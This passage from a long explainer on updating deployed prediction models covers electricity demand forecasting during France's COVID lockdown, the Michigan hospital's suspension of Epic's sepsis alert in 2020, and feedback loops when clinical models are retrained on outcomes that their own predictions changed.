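| Dynamic filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
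| Dynamic filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned GAM | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| The same, then fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| GAM treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted combination with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

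In the first month, updating the static filter every day was hardly better than leaving the model alone. By mid-March 2020, each of its estimates used about 3,000 days of data, so a few days of lockdown made almost no difference. Obst and colleagues show that the static filter's multipliers minimize the squared error over all past days, plus a small penalty, so refitting them from scratch would have given the same values, as with the transplant model. The problem was the weight given to old data, not the starting values, which can be the problem in neural networks.

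Resumed training worked once people limited the influence of the old data. The filters with a break did this through P, and fine-tuning did it by training only on days since the start of lockdown. The two methods had nearly the same error in the first month.

Adding a break at the known date of the lockdown reduced the dynamic filter's error in the first month from 3.66% to 2.73%. Without the break, the filter allowed for only gradual change, because the program had chosen Q from years without a crisis. The break made much less difference in the following weeks, because by then the filter had processed enough lockdown days to adjust.

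These results come from replaying past data, and the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts. Errors in live use would have been somewhat larger.

### Italy's head start

A filter can adapt to a shift only after it has made at least one bad forecast. To improve the forecasts for the first days, Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, where lockdown had begun a week earlier. They fine-tuned a similar model on the Italian data from 28 February onwards and noted how its coefficients changed. They then scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model's coefficients.

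On 16 and 17 March, this model's typical error (root mean square) was 1,984 megawatts (MW), compared with 2,674 MW for the dynamic filter with a break and 3,005 MW for the ordinary GAM. But Italian consumption later recovered faster than French consumption, and from mid-April the model that relied on Italy alone had about twice the error of the GAM that nobody had updated. The Italian data were a useful starting point, but French data had to replace them within weeks.

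The researchers added the Saturday model after they saw that daily demand curves had started to look like Saturday's. It did badly alone but improved the combined forecast in the first month. The combined forecast is a weighted average, so it can't be lower than the lowest forecast in it. At the start of lockdown, the other models predicted too much demand and the Saturday model too little, so averaging them brought the forecast closer to actual demand.

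In this study, people chose the inputs and which parts of the model to keep fixed, set the date and size of the break, picked Italy as a guide and came up with the Saturday model. The algorithms calculated the multipliers, the filter's Q and the weights in the combination. Setting the break was the most valuable human choice, but a rule that widens the uncertainty at every lockdown would be a mistake. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models*, a study of French substations, treats the country's second and third lockdowns as normal periods because consumption changed strongly only in the first.

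### A competition with daily forecasts

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes a public competition to find better methods for such conditions. Teams had to predict hourly demand in an undisclosed city for 30 consecutive days, from 18 January to 16 February 2021. They submitted a forecast for one day at a time and then received more of the actual data, as they would in a control room.

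Thirty-seven teams entered the evaluation and 20 finished. The organizers' benchmark repeated demand from the most recent complete day of the same type, such as the last Saturday. Only nine teams clearly beat it, and repeating a recent figure was also hard to improve on for the flu estimates.

All the top teams used data from recent days to retrain or update their models. The teams in first, third and fourth place combined forecasts from many models and gave more weight to the models that had recently done well. The best five teams' errors were 20% to 30% lower than the benchmark's.

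Two of the EDF researchers, de Vilmarest and Goude, won the competition. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) reports the average errors, in MW, of their individual models during the competition period. Average demand in the city was about 1,100 MW.

| How they updated the model | Linear model | GAM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all after 1 January 2020 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
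| Static filter | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| Static filter with break on 1 March 2020 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| Dynamic filter, Q chosen from data before 2020 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| The same with break on 1 March 2020 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Dynamic filter, Q chosen from 2020 data | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| VIKING | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |

The static filter with a break, which had done very well in the French study, made two of the three models much worse here. After a reset, new data gradually have less and less effect on a static filter's estimates. By January 2021 the filter was averaging over ten months that included both the first lockdown and the recovery, which may explain the result. A reset handles only one break, so someone has to notice the next one. The best single results came from choosing Q on data from 2020, which allowed for faster change every day.

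VIKING, a newer algorithm, estimates Q and R as the data arrive, so it can adapt faster or slower without anyone giving it a date. It did almost as well as the filter with the better Q. De Vilmarest and Goude also retrained a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) from scratch every day on all the data, and its error was 15.0 MW. This result suggests that, like the static filter, it gave the old data too much influence.

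De Vilmarest and Goude also kept changing their strategy by hand. On 1 February they added a simple benchmark to their forecast, and two days later they removed it because it made the results worse. For Monday 8 February they relied on a single model because it had been the best in the previous week and seemed to do especially well on Mondays. They won with an average error of 10.84 MW, but their first strategy would have had an error of 10.51 MW if they had kept it throughout. They concluded that they had judged the models on too few days and should have trusted the automatic weighting. OpenAI's engineers came to a similar view of the learning rates they had adjusted by hand before a match.

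Farrokhabadi and colleagues doubt that the results apply everywhere. The teams had many months of pandemic data to train on, so the competition did not test how well their methods forecast in the first days of a new crisis. The competition also covered one city for one month, and large combinations of models are expensive to maintain.

### Data on where people are

The competition's rules did not allow outside data, so the teams could adapt to the change but not measure its cause. Other researchers tried to add the missing input using location data from phones, which can show how many people are travelling, shopping or at work.

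*Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes an early method that transferred what a model had learned in one region to others, because few records of movement during a pandemic existed at the time. The researchers report that it outperformed conventional forecasts more than threefold in simulations for regions in the United States and Europe. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) uses a simpler method, a linear correction based on mobility and fitted to the forecasting model's recent errors. The correction improved accuracy by roughly 25–40%, and mobility was more useful than electricity prices or the number of confirmed cases.

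A comparison with conventional forecasts doesn't show whether daily updating would have achieved the same gain without the new data. The next shift in French electricity demand allowed a fairer test. In 2022, gas supplies from Russia fell, many French nuclear plants were offline, and the government asked people to save energy. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) estimates that demand between 10 October 2022 and 1 March 2023 was 10.6% lower than temperature and season would predict. The two largest sudden changes it found in five years of data were the start of this period and the first lockdown.

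Their new input came from Orange, a mobile network operator with 30–40% of the French market. From the number of phones in each area, they calculated an index of how many people were at work. They tested each method's forecasts for September 2022 to February 2023, with and without the mobile-phone data. The table gives the typical error in gigawatts.

| Method | Without phone data | With phone data |
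|---|---|---|
| GAM, not updated | 2.3 | 2.17 |
| Static filter | 2.1 | 1.72 |
| Dynamic filter | 1.4 | 1.20 |
| VIKING | 1.5 | 1.24 |
| Weighted combination | 1.4 | 1.16 |

The phone data reduced the error of the best forecast, the weighted combination, by about 15%, or about 10% when measured as average percentage error. Both reductions were larger than chance would explain. But updating the model was more effective than adding phone data, and doing both was better still. The dynamic filter reduced the GAM's error by almost 40% without any new data, while the phone data alone reduced it by only 6%.

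One likely reason is that the index measures only part of what changed. It can show that offices are empty, but not that households have turned down their heating. Doumèche and colleagues also caution that they cannot separate the effect of remote working from that of economic growth or employment.

Another drawback of the phone data was that EDF did not own them. Google had published free reports on people's movements since the pandemic, but stopped updating them in mid-October 2022, just as French demand fell. EDF's researchers could use the phone data because they worked with a colleague at Orange. Updating a filter, by contrast, needs no outside partner and little computing. In *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025), which also tests on the energy crisis, the static filter took 1.7 seconds to run, and the search through 10,000 combinations for the dynamic filter's Q took 48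 minutes.

### Adapting without a date

More recently, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) returned to the French lockdown in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* with MELO, a method meant to work without a person declaring a break. It starts with seven ordinary forecasting models, trained on data up to 2018 and not updated afterwards. Sixteen correction models then combine the seven forecasts. Each correction model discounts old data at a different rate, from a memory of about 20 days to no discounting at all. A final step gives more weight to whichever forecasts have recently reduced the error.

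When lockdown began, the weight moved quickly to corrections with a short memory. In hindsight, the best single memory was about 1,000 days before lockdown, about 44 days during it and over 3,000 days afterwards, so no fixed choice would have been best throughout. The corrections can also move the forecast above or below all seven original forecasts, so MELO does not need a specially designed Saturday model.

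The comparison included TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data that predicts from past examples supplied with each request. Wang and colleagues gave it all the data available up to each day, with and without an index of how strict government measures were. The figures are typical errors in MW.

| Method | Before lockdown | During lockdown | After lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM, not updated | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 |
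| TabICL | 670 | 2,944 | 687 |
| TabICL with the index | 668 | 1,133 | 700 |
| Combination of the seven models | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| The same with VIKING corrections | 634 | 1,185 | 600 |
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |

The index greatly improved TabICL's forecasts during lockdown and made almost no difference at other times. MELO did slightly better without it, which suggests that, as at the kiosk, fast adaptation can make up for a missing input if the change lasts long enough. The index was still useful, however. When the researchers added the forecast from TabICL with the index to MELO, the error over the whole period fell from 656 to 621 MW, and a closer integration reduced it to 602 MW.

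This evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of studies. Goude co-wrote the 2020 lockdown study, the winning competition entry, the phone-data study and the MELO paper, among others. The lockdown that Wang and colleagues used lasted 56 days and was well known when they designed MELO, although they chose its settings using only data from 2018. On two other datasets, where the original models all made similar errors, MELO improved the forecasts by less than 0.5%.

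Updating is also useful without a crisis. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (Drobac, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of French demand two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026. A GAM fitted to data up to 2023 had a typical error of 1,504 MW, and updating it with a Kalman filter reduced this to 1,280 MW. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model used without training on French data, had an error of 1,774 MW and did worst on public holidays and during cold spells.

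Drobac and colleagues' own method, which also describes how temperature and demand have recently changed, had the lowest error, 1,168 MW. They update its Kalman filter every day except public holidays and working days that fall between two days off. They skip those days because the errors are a poor guide to normal demand, and a filter that learned from them would carry the holiday's effect into the following week's forecasts.

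## A hospital sepsis alert switched off in April 2020

The pandemic also disrupted a model meant to warn staff of sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. The model came from Epic Systems, the company that supplies the hospital's electronic health records. The hospital could not adjust the model's weights, whereas EDF's researchers could correct their demand model whenever new figures came in. The hospital stopped the alerts in April 2020.

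### Who noticed and who decided

The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression that Epic fitted to 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Its inputs include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and at Michigan a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

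Nurses were the first to notice a problem, reporting that alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The alerts stopped between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI decided to turn them off. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician and co-author of the letter, chaired that committee.

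The committee acted on complaints from staff, and Singh and his co-authors do not report any measurement of the model's accuracy during those weeks. They also do not mention a replacement for the alert, so nurses and doctors presumably went back to recognizing sepsis without it.

The hospital later brought back the model, which the letter describes as decommissioned. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that Michigan was using the original version for live alerts before a newer one replaced it in November 2024.

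### Fever with two common causes

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the excess alerts to a change in patients that altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Some invented numbers show how alerts can increase while the model stays the same.

| | Patients before | With fever and fast breathing | Patients during the pandemic | With fever and fast breathing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
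| Bacterial sepsis | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 160 |
| Neither | 950 | 95 | 750 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 1,000 | 275 |

Before the pandemic, 40 of the 135 patients with both signs have bacterial sepsis (30%). During the pandemic, 40 of 275 do (15%). A model with fixed weights still gives these patients the old risk, and it flags twice as many of them. This is a concept shift, and the hidden context is whether a patient has the coronavirus.

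Recalibration could halve the stated risk, but it could not separate the 40 patients with bacterial sepsis from the other 235. A coronavirus test result would help much more, because 40 of the 115 patients with both signs who test negative have bacterial sepsis, or 35%. But the result would have to arrive before the alert, and some patients have both infections.

Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table, because a severe viral infection can damage organs and so count as sepsis. An alert for such a patient may be correct but still prompt treatment meant for bacterial infections, such as antibiotics, which don't work against viruses. The fault is then partly in the alert's objective, and somebody has to decide whether the alert should find every patient with sepsis or only those who need the hospital's usual sepsis treatment.

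### Alerts in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses' impression matched the number of alerts and whether other hospitals had the same problem. They collected the model's scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case, used an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The figures are daily totals for all 24 hospitals.

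| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From the week starting three weeks before the first case to the week starting three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. It generally rose at larger hospitals but varied more at smaller ones.

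Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were missing. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or ill in a different way.

Wong and colleagues confirmed the extra workload but not a loss of accuracy, because they did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Even a perfectly accurate model would produce more alerts if more patients had sepsis. The fever explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

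### A weak model before the pandemic

The model had performed poorly at Michigan even before COVID-19. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking measure also used for the transplant model, was 0.63; random guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents and earlier studies with other health systems had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

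With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 12% of these involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

Later research suggested that even 0.63 overstated the model's accuracy. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that when researchers kept only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, the model did no better than chance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROCs from that study as 0.62 for all predictions and 0.47 for those made before treatment.

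Epic disputed the 2021 validation in a statement reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The company said the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs.

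The argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan used a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6. It could not have improved the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The definition of sepsis better explains at least part of the disagreement. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful in treating patients. When Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model, its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three common definitions they used, with the same patients and the same scores.

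The change in patients must have caused the rise in alerts, because the model was just as weak in January 2020, when the share of patients with an alert was steady at 9% to 10%. That weakness meant most alerts were false even before the rise, so staff had little reason to put up with more of them. The model would still have been poor if the old mix of patients had returned. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the original version in two county emergency departments in Texas using data from 2023. It detected 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

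### What the hospital could change

Authority over the system was split between Epic and the hospital, and the split moved when Epic released a second version in 2022.

| Part of the system | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and inputs | Epic | Epic, though each hospital matches the inputs to its own records |
| Weights | Epic | Hospital, by training on its own patients |
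| Alert threshold | Hospital | Hospital |
| Whether staff receive alerts | Hospital | Hospital |

In April 2020 the hospital could therefore raise the threshold or stop the alerts. Raising it would have reduced the workload, but patients with COVID-19 and patients with bacterial sepsis can have the same score, and no threshold can separate them when they do. Administrators could read the formula, as Epic pointed out, but this did not let them refit it or add a coronavirus test.

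Resuming training would have been difficult even if Michigan had fully controlled the weights. Three weeks of data contained few confirmed cases of bacterial sepsis among COVID-19 patients, and the staff needed to check the records were busy with the pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues list both temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses to such an event and say the choice depends on the cause. Of the two, Michigan could carry out only deactivation by itself.

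The hospital was also mostly responsible for finding out whether the model worked. The US Food and Drug Administration did not have to review the model before use, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out, and no formal system monitored its performance across hospitals.

### A version trained on each hospital's patients

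The second version replaces the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, Epic set the architecture, inputs and training settings. Hospital staff then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from January to May 2023. Dutta and colleagues call this step local training, but Wong and colleagues call it fine-tuning, which would mean adjusting weights that Epic had already trained.

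In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version in live use across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

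The original version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and performed worse than the new version at every site. Epic had also changed the architecture, and no site tested the new version without local training, so it is unclear whether local training caused the improvement. Thresholds differed so much between sites that a hospital using Emory's threshold of 37 could miss many more patients with sepsis than Emory did.

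Michigan had the lowest accuracy of the four. It treats complicated cases, and more of its patients develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them.

False alarms are still common. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Dutta and colleagues found a similar trade-off at Mass General Brigham, where they ran the model on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing anyone the scores. At the threshold with the best balance, it detected 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, about nine for every true case.

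The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In the Massachusetts test, its AUROC did not fall when the researchers used only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In the four-site study, the corresponding falls were at most 0.02.

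A hospital with this version can refit the weights after a shift, but probably not fast enough for a pandemic. Mass General Brigham used five months of records, while Michigan's nurses had asked for relief within four weeks. Epic would still decide whether to add a new input, such as a coronavirus test. Neither evaluation covers a shift as large as the first wave of COVID-19. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations with 731 hospitals on the second version and more than 100 organizations still on the first.

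### The cost of switching it off

The validation at Michigan allows a rough estimate of how many patients might be worse off when a hospital withdraws the alert. Over ten and a half months before the pandemic, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about four a week. To find them, staff would have had to check about 150 flagged stays a week. A pause would probably affect fewer than four patients a week, since an alert helps only if someone responds to it and the earlier treatment changes the outcome.

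There is little evidence on whether the alert reduces deaths. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found a possible improvement in outcomes with Epic's model. It compared one hospital system before and after the alert was introduced, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead doctors to record milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, and doctors then add 50 mild cases of whom one dies, recorded mortality falls from 20% to 14% even though no lives were saved.

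Sepsis alerts in general may do some good. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies that measured mortality and finds a 19% lower risk of death with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Those studies took place in emergency departments, whereas Michigan's threshold of 6 applied to patients already admitted. An average over many systems is also weak evidence about one with an AUROC of 0.63.

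A hospital that turns an alert back on can measure the benefit by calculating scores in the background during the pause, restoring the alerts ward by ward in random order, and comparing how soon patients receive antibiotics and how many die. Measuring the benefit is harder once every ward has the alert, partly because treatment prompted by the model then affects the records used to judge it. The four health systems in the 2026 study did not run both versions silently side by side because the systems depended on the alerts for patient care, according to Wong and colleagues. The study was not designed to measure whether those alerts reduced deaths.

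## Retraining on data that the model has already changed

Suppose a hospital's model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, doctors treat her early, and she recovers. Her record now combines the warning signs with a good outcome. If engineers retrain the model on many such records, it learns that patients with these signs are fairly safe and predicts a lower risk for the next one. This happens even though the records are accurate and the training works as designed, because the records describe patients who were treated early after the model flagged them. Doctors need to know what would happen without that treatment.

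The letter about Michigan's sepsis alert listed retraining as a possible response when a model stops fitting its patients. But when doctors act on the model's predictions, they change the data later used to retrain it, which can mislead engineers even if they have plenty of data, suitable inputs and good starting weights.

### One risk estimate, refitted every period

Take patients with a particular set of warning signs, of whom 60% deteriorate without treatment. The higher the predicted risk, the more intensively doctors treat them, so that each ten percentage points of predicted risk prevent five points of actual deterioration. If engineers refit the model on the latest records after every period, then

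new prediction = 0.6 − 0.5 × previous prediction.

| Period | Prediction in use | Share of patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.4125 |
| After many refits | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The prediction settles at 0.4, and 40% of the patients deteriorate, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but the risk without treatment is still 0.6. A model trained from random weights on the same records would also predict 0.4, so comparing the two models would not reveal the problem.

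Retraining has also made the patients worse off. With the first model, 30 in 100 deteriorated, compared with 40 in 100 with the final one. The first model looked badly wrong because it predicted 60 cases and only 30 occurred, but doctors prevented the other 30 because the prediction was so high.

More data would not help, since it would only bring the first refit closer to 0.3. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of refitting "naive updating" and shows that a model's actual performance can get worse even as the methods for fitting it improve.

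If doctors respond more strongly, the refits may never settle. With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the balance point is about 0.27. Starting from 0.3, the predictions go to 0.24, 0.31, 0.23 and 0.33, swinging more widely each time, and the thirteenth refit gives a risk below zero. Starting from 0.6, the first refit gives −0.12. A real model can't output a negative risk, so it would alternate between 0 and 0.6, and doctors would leave these patients untreated in one period and treat them all intensively in the next.

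### When repeated retraining converges

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. One of their examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes the customer more likely to default.

They study what happens if engineers repeatedly fit the best model for the data that the previous model produced. This procedure converges to a single stable model if

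ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. When the weights change, the data distribution can move by at most ε times the size of that change. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

The other two numbers describe the loss, the error measure that training minimizes. The loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. It must also be smooth, which means its slope changes at most β times as fast as the weights or the data.

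In the patient example, with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1 for the refits to converge. They therefore converge when ε is 0.5 and diverge when it is 1.2. At 0.5, each refit halves the distance to the stable prediction, from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may still converge, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The guarantee generally doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss generally isn't strongly convex. The theory also assumes that the same model would produce the same data whenever people deployed it, so it doesn't account for outside changes such as a pandemic or a new treatment.

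Engineers can sometimes stabilize retraining by keeping older data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from several earlier versions of the model converges for a broader class of problems. In the example with 1.2, refitting on equal shares of data from the last two periods makes the predictions settle, but at 0.27, which is even further from the untreated risk.

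A stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining would return the same model. It may not be the most accurate model people could deploy, because a different model would produce different data. In the patient example, again with 0.5, the difference between the stable model and the most accurate one is small.

| Model | Prediction | Patients in 100 who deteriorate | Mean squared error in use |
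|---|---|---|---|
| First model, never updated | 0.6 | 30 | 0.300 |
| Stable model | 0.4 | 40 | 0.240 |
| Most accurate model | 0.425 | 39 | 0.239 |

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those for convergence, stable models and the most accurate models lie close together, though the gap can still be noticeable. In their example, a coin's bias depends on the prediction. Suppose one side would come up 70% of the time if the prediction had no effect, and a higher prediction for that side makes it more likely. With a moderate effect (0.25 in their formula), the stable model predicts 77%, which is the true figure. A model that predicts 90% is wrong, because the true figure is then 80%, but its squared error is lower (0.170 compared with 0.179) because its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

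The most accurate model is therefore not necessarily the best one for the people it affects. In the table, the first model has the highest error, but the fewest patients deteriorate when it is used. Whether a hospital should prefer it depends on the cost and harm of the extra treatment, which the theory does not account for.

### Simulated deployments in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of the problem in hospitals in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They could not observe how doctors would have responded to a model, so they simulated those responses by changing some of the recorded outcomes.

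In the first scenario, a model predicts death after admission to intensive care. Vaid and colleagues divided the records into ten periods of equal length, trained the model on one and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, they changed the outcome to survival, as if doctors had acted on the warnings and saved the patients. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

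They always set the alert threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. Their 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, reports that in the Boston data, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 and the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 when the model's use saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths it correctly predicted. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the example above.

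The loss is surprisingly large for so few changed outcomes, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff paid them less attention. If a few patients with low scores die, engineers may have to lower the alert threshold a long way to catch 90% of deaths, and many more survivors then trigger an alert.

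The second scenario shows that the problem can also affect a new model. A hospital first uses a model to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and later develops a separate model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. By preventing kidney injuries, the first model prevented between 18 and 185 of these deaths, depending on how effective Vaid and colleagues assumed it to be. The mortality model then had 8% to 15% lower specificity than one trained on unaltered records. Because the mortality model was new, neither earlier weights nor its own past use could have caused this drop.

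In the third scenario, the hospital uses both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which makes the other model's prediction out of date. These changes reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The effect was small when doctors seldom acted on predictions. When doctors followed 10% of predictions, acting on the other model invalidated 118 of 23,053 kidney predictions. When they followed 75%, it invalidated 5,841.

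Vaid and colleagues conclude that no updating method seems to work in every situation. They acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much that will help, and the size of the loss depends on both.

### False alarms that come true

A feedback loop can also make a model overestimate risk. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If doctors believe the prediction, they may give painkillers and comfort instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The records then make the prediction look correct.

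Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive care stays from the Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. They changed a survivor's recorded outcome to death whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted the prediction. They began with a threshold at which the model flagged 20% of survivors. This false positive rate, measured on unaltered records, rose steadily over repeated updates.

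After every update, the engineers in this simulation reset the threshold to bring the false alarm rate back to 20%. But they had to calculate that rate from the altered records, in which many of the false alarms no longer counted as false. The logistic regression's AUROC also stayed about the same, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order while flagging more and more of them.

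Models that Adam and colleagues updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. With the loop, refitting on only the latest year was among the worst options, while refitting on all the data, including the original training data, was among the best. The opposite was true for French electricity demand during lockdown, because the old data no longer reflected current conditions and the forecasts had not changed how much electricity people used.

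The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors trusted 50% to 90% of the model's predictions instead of all of them. Reviewing individual outputs therefore also protects the data for future training.

A second paper by the same group, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), calls this process error amplification. The term covers only wrong predictions that come true, not correct warnings that prevent the outcome. The group found that error amplification was worse in larger neural networks when the initial false positive rate was high, because these networks could fit the false outcomes more closely.

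The choice of threshold also mattered. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, flagged 19% of survivors. A more cautious threshold flagged 9% and scored slightly lower at first, but it generally led to a better model after a few years of updates. Catching errors after the prediction helped even more. A model with a false positive rate of 20% stayed more accurate than one with a rate of 10% when half of the first model's false alarms were caught before they came true and none of the second's were.

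Both papers mostly describe a worst case, in which doctors follow every prediction and every false alarm ends in death. They help identify which ways of updating are most vulnerable, but we can't use them to estimate how quickly a real hospital's model would deteriorate.

### A measurement from a Toronto hospital

Evidence from deployed systems is thin. The most direct comes from a research poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025). It examines whether St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto should retrain CHARTwatch, a model used since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate.

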